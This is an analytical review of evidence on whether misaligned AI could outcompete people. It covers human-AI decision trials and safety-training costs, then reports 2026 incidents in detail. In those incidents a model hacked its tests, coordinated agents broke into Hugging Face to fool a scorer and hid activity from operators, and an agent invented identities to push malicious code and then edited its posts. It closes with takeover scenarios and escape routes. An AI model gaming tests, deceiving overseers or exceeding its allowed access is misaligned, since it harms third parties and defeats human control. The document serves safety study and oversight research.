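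Help from AI can also make work slower. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. Better scores on written cases may not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at Kenyan clinics that found no significant difference in treatment failures, which were rare with or without AI.

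AI has a larger lead in business forecasting. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 Kickstarter crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The projects were still raising funds, so nobody could look up the answers. The best model ranked 79% of pairs of projects correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model. But 30 projects is a small sample, and nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best.

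*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from a stronger one. Suppose an AI's forecasts are typically wrong by 10 points and a person's by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically wrong by about 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is wrong by about 10.9, and the AI would do better alone. AI systems can also correct each other. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's model reviewed its own work.

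These experiments suggest that if humans kept the final say on every decision, AI-assisted humanity would perform worse wherever AI is better. But they only measured decision quality when the AI was trying to help. Human checks on a possibly misaligned AI are also meant to catch sabotage, and none of these trials included any. The scores therefore reflected the loss when a doctor overruled good advice, but not the benefit of having a doctor who would stop a deliberately harmful prescription.

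### What safety training costs

Developers can also build restraint into an AI by training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Early results were mixed on whether this training reduces a model's other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. But in 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that such training made small models worse at standard language tests and large ones better. The same year, researchers at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Doing what users ask is part of being aligned, and it also makes a model more useful.

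The loss of reasoning ability from safety training has been easier to see in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in a model with 32 billion parameters after training it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, using either short, fixed reasoning or long reasoning. The table gives the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests, its score on one of them (GPQA, a set of very hard science questions), and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

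| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| After refusals with short reasoning | 32.5% | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 51.5% | 30.8% |

The short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason at length, perhaps because they taught it to stop thinking early on every kind of question. The loss therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model. Another model in the same study fell only from 55.6% to 54.5% on GPQA after the long refusals, but it also became only slightly safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost less because a closely related model had written the training examples. The researchers who created the long examples had reported that these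 examples improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this improvement.

Researchers have since looked for safety training methods that weaken reasoning less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as freezing the parts of a network that matter most for reasoning while the rest learns to refuse. The 2025 survey found that such methods had reduced the safety tax but still caused a small loss of reasoning ability.

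Even if safety training greatly reduces a model's capabilities, this might not put people at a disadvantage against a misaligned AI. An AI that came out of a company's ordinary training would have gone through the same safety training and lost the same capabilities, unless it managed to retrain itself. The studies also measure only the effect of training models to refuse dangerous questions. Nobody knows how to reliably train a model to work faithfully for people over months, so how much capability that training would remove is unknown.

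### What reinforcement learning adds

If restraint can make a model worse, training it single-mindedly for results might make it better. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. They let models try each problem many times, before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

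$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at problem A while it stops finding the solution to problem B:

| | Chance per attempt on A | Chance per attempt on B | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In every family of models that Yue and colleagues tested, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more in 128 attempts before the training than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the untrained model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 hard problems that it occasionally solved.

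Later work suggests that the limit is not fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Models trained this way improved both when they had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. But some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had found that models can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's answers.

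Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, that could matter a great deal for an agent, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models on problems with a single answer, and said that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the results. Reinforcement learning did find new strategies in Go.

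Developers can train AI that serves people in the same way, provided they can score what people want.

### Optimising the wrong measure

Developers often can't directly measure what they want from an AI, so they use a proxy. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the AI is trained to produce answers that score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an AI is optimised too strongly for that score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised a language model for the proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

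The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. The gold score followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

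Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own values of α and β. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

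Best-of-n sampling shifts a model's output only slowly as the number of answers grows. If quality peaked when choosing from 1,000 answers, choosing from 60,000 would lose about 9% of the gain, and it would take about 50 billion to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning can shift the output much further, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

The fall in quality suggests that the model was producing kinds of answers that the proxy badly overrates. Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to cause it. If the errors follow a bell curve and account for half the variation in proxy scores, half of any apparent improvement is still real, so more optimisation still helps. Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger one did not over-optimise more.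 Both models are tiny by today's standards.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits some newer training methods that have no separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of human feedback. Developers therefore can't easily calculate how much feedback they need before optimising a model harder.

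The falling curve shows that the answers were getting worse, but it doesn't show that a misaligned AI would be less capable. The model's proxy score was still rising. An AI whose actual goal was a high score would be succeeding, just as a paperclip maximiser would be succeeding while it ruined everything people cared about.

### A model that cheated on its test

Reward hacking has now made it hard to measure what some models can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

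| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

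The lowest figure may understate a misaligned AI's ability to outcompete people, because it counts every broken rule as a failure and an AI trying to gain power would not care about the rules. Finding a way into hidden files takes persistence and technical skill, which would also help an AI break into computers or deceive an auditor. An equally able AI that followed its instructions would have fewer ways to succeed.

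The highest figure is almost certainly too high, because it counts tasks that the model never did. A model can copy an expected answer only if somebody has already worked it out, so it could not get the design of a better chip or a new vaccine this way. Falsifying a report about a factory would not produce any goods either. A model that has learned to look for shortcuts may also be worse at ordinary work. If a programmer changes the tests until they pass, the program is still faulty, and customers will discover the faults when they use it.

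Reward hacking would therefore help a misaligned AI most against things people have built, such as software, tests and oversight systems, and least when the AI had to make something work in the physical world. Reward hacking could also expose the AI's misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, most of which was fairly open. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

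## What AI agents have done in real systems

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating METR could not score reliably in June. The other was a research model of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts, making this the best-documented case so far of AI agents acting together against their operators' wishes.

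### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

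On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where it could leave messages for other agents, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed this exchange in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI gave them six days on its premises.

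The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer. One agent became the main organiser after taking over the notes of the agent that had started the message board. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

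On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of those that already regularly used the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private collections of code.

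Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the attack lost its leading coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped them, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. The two aims overlap, but agents that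 study how they are scored are harder to supervise than agents that only copy answers.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, saying this would be manipulative. Judging by its name on the message board, it was the same agent that had found the Hugging Face login details.

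The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never set up the check they feared. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out at the start. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check, and broke into a company in the process. Their mistake was understandable, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not find out how the scorer worked and then try again. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to send the others information about the scorer.

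The attack fits the thesis of instrumental convergence quite well. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, yet 66 of the 100 mentioned a broader interest in getting login details or shared computing resources. However, they may have been repeating a habit from training rather than reasoning from their goal. OpenAI found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during training and had sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

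### How long people took to notice

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents in training first left each other notes in May, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking the same hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared system, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the system, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood how significant the first incident was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

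Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were now breaking into more of OpenAI's systems. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and shut down the research model by 25 July.

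Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its servers, while their developer took 12 days from the first message to realise what they had done. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, to reconstruct about 17,600 events for its investigation. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. This is a small real-life example of an alignment tax, which fell on the defenders because safeguards against misuse kept them from using some of the best AI, while the attacking agents ran with their safeguards switched off.

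The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt by AI developers, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. The victim had gone to the police before OpenAI said anything, and OpenAI's own account includes several embarrassing failures.

### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, starting in April, in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the tests. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

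The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company's system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for the research model but generous for Opus 4.7, although in two of its four runs Opus decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

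The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

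Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. This rate, about one run in five, is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had switched off safeguards, and mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. One agent also left behind accounts and advice that later agents found and used. Still, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

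| Who ran the agents | Activity began | Operator noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic | April | Late July | Anthropic found the break-ins later, in its records |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI stopped all the runs |

These operators kept records of nearly everything their agents did, but still took between three days and three months to notice, even though the agents had not tried very hard to hide from people. In OpenAI's case, about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked actions, but these were small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That could turn out to be right if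 future agents become more careful about what they write down.

### Agents running a shop

AI agents have been much less impressive at ordinary business. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench simulation, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The AI was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

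Later that year Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive, and also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. The AI chief executive contributed little to this, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it quoted a price helped more. The AIs also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, before an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Wall Street Journal journalists talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

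All the models that ran these shops were older than the ones in the 2026 incidents, the first of them by more than a year, so some of the difference is due to improvements in the models. Running a shop was also a harder test in one respect, because customers talked to the AI and tried to take advantage of it. Developers train assistants to please the people they talk to, which is a handicap when a customer asks for a discount. A misaligned AI that did not care about pleasing anyone might bargain better, though it would still need to notice when someone was lying to it.

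### Persistence and coordination

The persistence that makes agents useful also seems to have led them to misbehave. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could spend longer thinking. An agent with little time to think usually has to stop before it has tried everything the rules allow.

The agents also organised themselves quickly. Within five days they had personal mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files, and digital signatures, which they introduced after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things that no single agent could have done, even with much more time. But its procedures often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The group found no general way past the scorer during the period studied,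 and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

None of the agents told a human what was going on, and Wijk and colleagues found only a handful that even considered it. Suppose that each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm. The probability that all of them would stay silent is then

$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009$$

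or less than one in a thousand. Either the chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Both are plausible, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and they were reading each other's messages. A human conspiracy of 700 people would have to worry about informers. People who rely on AI to watch other AI therefore have good reason to use different models, and to give each of them an easy way to report a problem. Some of the agents that considered reporting thought that they had no way to do so.

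After an agent is switched off, other agents can still use what it left behind until someone deletes it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator control of the shared system. AISI's agents also continued other agents' work.

### How far these cases reach

We know only about the incidents that someone discovered and disclosed. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had published its findings, and AISI is still checking its past tests for similar behaviour. Six runs out of 141,006 is a tiny share, but developers that have not searched their records could have cases too. The evidence may also overstate the risk in ordinary use, because nearly all of it comes from tests in which agents were told to hack something and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments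 that its normal product set-up can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task, though nobody has confirmed this independently. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

The records of the Hugging Face attack were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. This weakens their investigation, because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

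All these agents also depended on their operators for computing power. OpenAI's agents could use outside machines to store files and pass on instructions, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. Anthropic found no case in which a model had copied itself elsewhere. An AI that did escape would have to find its own chips and a way to pay for them. Mythos 5 had a much smaller version of this problem while preparing its booby-trapped package. It needed an email account, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, but all of them failed, and it had to look for an email provider that didn't require one.

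## Scenario studies of conflict and displacement

Scenario studies examine what could happen if misaligned AI had plenty of chips and money of its own, which none of the agents in the 2026 incidents had. Some focus on how AI could win, and others on what would stop it.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's argument in his *Cold Takes* essay relies more on the number of AIs than on superhuman intelligence. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first AI with human-level skills could then run a huge number of copies. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. Because the copies would not sleep, each could work all 8,760 hours of the year,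 compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. At human speed, they would do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

Those figures were for AI arriving around 2036. Today's largest training runs probably use around 10^27 operations, a thousandth as many, but language models also take less computation to run than Karnofsky assumed. If a model needs 200 billion operations to produce a word and writes ten words a second, about four times as fast as people talk, it uses 2 × 10^12 operations per second.

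| Assumptions | Training | Running one copy, per second | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | about 320 million |
| Recent training, Karnofsky's running cost | 10^27 | 10^14 | about 320,000 |
| Recent training, current language model | 10^27 | 2 × 10^12 | about 16 million |

The last figure is probably too high, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Three million copies at 30 times human speed would do as much thinking as 90 million people working without a break. The hardware for a very large AI workforce therefore exists or soon will, though current models can't do everything those people could.

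The AI copies would start on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky suggests they could avoid this by recruiting people to rent servers and buy property for them, or by faking records so that a company believed they were doing its work. Once they had a safe base, they could earn money, build factories and gain allies until governments hesitated to attack. If people ran very few AIs, a single escaped copy might rent or break into idle computers and multiply there.

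He replies that rival AIs would not keep each other in check if they shared an interest in defeating people and were willing to cooperate. That is true, but it assumes that few AIs would side with people. If a tenth of the copies were misaligned and the rest were loyal, people would have nine times as many copies on their side as against them. The copy count makes it plausible that AI could outnumber humanity, but it doesn't show how many of the copies would work against people.

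### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and uses AI to speed up its own research. The company then finds evidence that its best AI is misaligned. In one ending, it slows down, builds AI whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control. In the other, it keeps racing. The AI wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and builds a vast robot economy. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle.

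In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say that the scenario is roughly their mode, or most likely outcome, and that their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later. A mode can still be unlikely, just as seven is the most common total from two dice but comes up only one time in six. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race would encourage carelessness about safety, but they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

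In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's superintelligence for the sake of argument but disputes the ending. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so he would expect similar progress against engineered diseases. His rough guess is that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5.

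Together, these defences would cut transmission 18-fold. Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But a tenfold reduction would not stop measles, because a person with it infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. An attacker who knew about the defences could also choose a weapon to get around them.

Buterin is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. He argues that if developers have AI that finds faults as well as an attacker's does, they can fix their software before releasing it. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for essential systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. He wants people to have loyal AI advisers, running on their own devices, to protect them against manipulation. He doesn't expect people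 to come through a war unharmed, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful. Such deterrence could save lives, but it would leave the AI powerful.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival superintelligence loyal to people could block any particular attack. His scenario has no such rival because nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone. The misaligned AI could also use its lead to arrange mergers or drive other companies out of business. People would then depend on it for their defences, and it could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

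In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggested a test in which the company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defence projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and investigate any good idea the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on whether an omission was sinister. He also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought the lag might matter little because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

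Other participants considered a scenario with several misaligned AIs. One expected the AIs to join forces and divide what they won. Another replied that one AI might do better by helping people defeat the others in return for a larger share. A third objected that people would have no way to enforce such a bargain.

Buterin is right that the scenario gives defenders too little of the progress it gives the attacker. But his defences need AI that people can trust, and air filters and secure software would not defeat an AI that already commanded the armies and factories of the two largest economies. Kokotajlo accepts that events would probably be messier than his story. The outcome depends mainly on whether several developers have similarly capable AI and whether at least one has AI that is loyal.

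### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

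| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and spread out, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Faster climate change from carbon dioxide | No | People could move to places that remained habitable, such as the poles |
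| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Plausibly | The AI would have to organise industrial production without inspectors stopping it |

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept operating after society collapsed.

The study examined extinction, which is much harder to bring about than outcompeting civilisation. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, who would be unable to compete with a functioning AI. The finding about nuclear war is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The list of four requirements is more useful, because an AI that wanted control would also need physical access and human help, at least at first.

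A related fear is that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear forces before the country could retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that governments might still fire first in a crisis if they believed their forces were vulnerable.

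By most accounts, current systems fall short of what the RAND team described. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that these systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

### Officials face an AI they can't identify

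Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), examined how a government might respond. It ran a two-hour exercise four times, with 50 participants in all. About a third were current or former American officials, and most of the others were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had spread through networks worldwide and were seizing factories.

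The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war in the Pacific. If an AI had acted on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could not easily do both. They also didn't know which systems the government could shut down, or how, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

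The designers gave the agents this head start, so the exercise is better evidence of poor preparation than of an AI's chances. But the confusion about the attacker was realistic, because Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its servers in 2026.

### From a possible route to a likely one

A scenario can show that a route to catastrophe is possible if each step could happen and the steps fit together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route into four steps: an AI causes harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to preserve or restore what they need to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole route. They describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but accept that there is no agreed way to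 measure either.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely if the previous ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%, even though every step seems likely. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story. But there may be other routes to the same result. If there were eight such scenarios and they were independent, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 60%. They probably wouldn't be independent. If all eight required people to overlook a misaligned AI for a year, and the chance of that was 20%, the total could not be above 20%.

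To estimate the probability of a takeover, we would therefore need to know how many routes exist, how likely each step is and which steps the routes share. Nobody knows these things. AISafety.info ends its list of possible strategies with "things we've never thought of at all", which is a fair warning that blocking every known route may not make people safe. But no study can test a strategy that nobody has described, so we can't use the warning to estimate how likely a takeover is.

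### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the usual argument moves too quickly from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say an AI gets it mainly through the access people allow it. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "slippery" concepts such as superintelligence have made it hard to think clearly about this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and human jobs to consist increasingly of directing AI. They therefore want to limit what AI systems can access, monitor them, and stop them when something goes wrong.

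*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish expects profits and US-China competition to remove many of the obstacles to adoption.

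Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Christiano (2023) treats AI's power as dependent on deployment. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagines a world where AI systems already run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most software, and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people are too slow and understand too little of what is happening. He thinks that if all these systems wanted to take control from people, they would probably succeed. By contrast, he thought people would probably be all right if every system of the same general type that existed in 2023 turned on them at once.

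Christiano expects AI to become able to take over even if things go well. In a good future, he thinks, people don't let it reach that point until they have strong reasons to believe that it won't try. So he and the Princeton researchers mainly disagree about whether people will hand over that much control before they can trust the systems.

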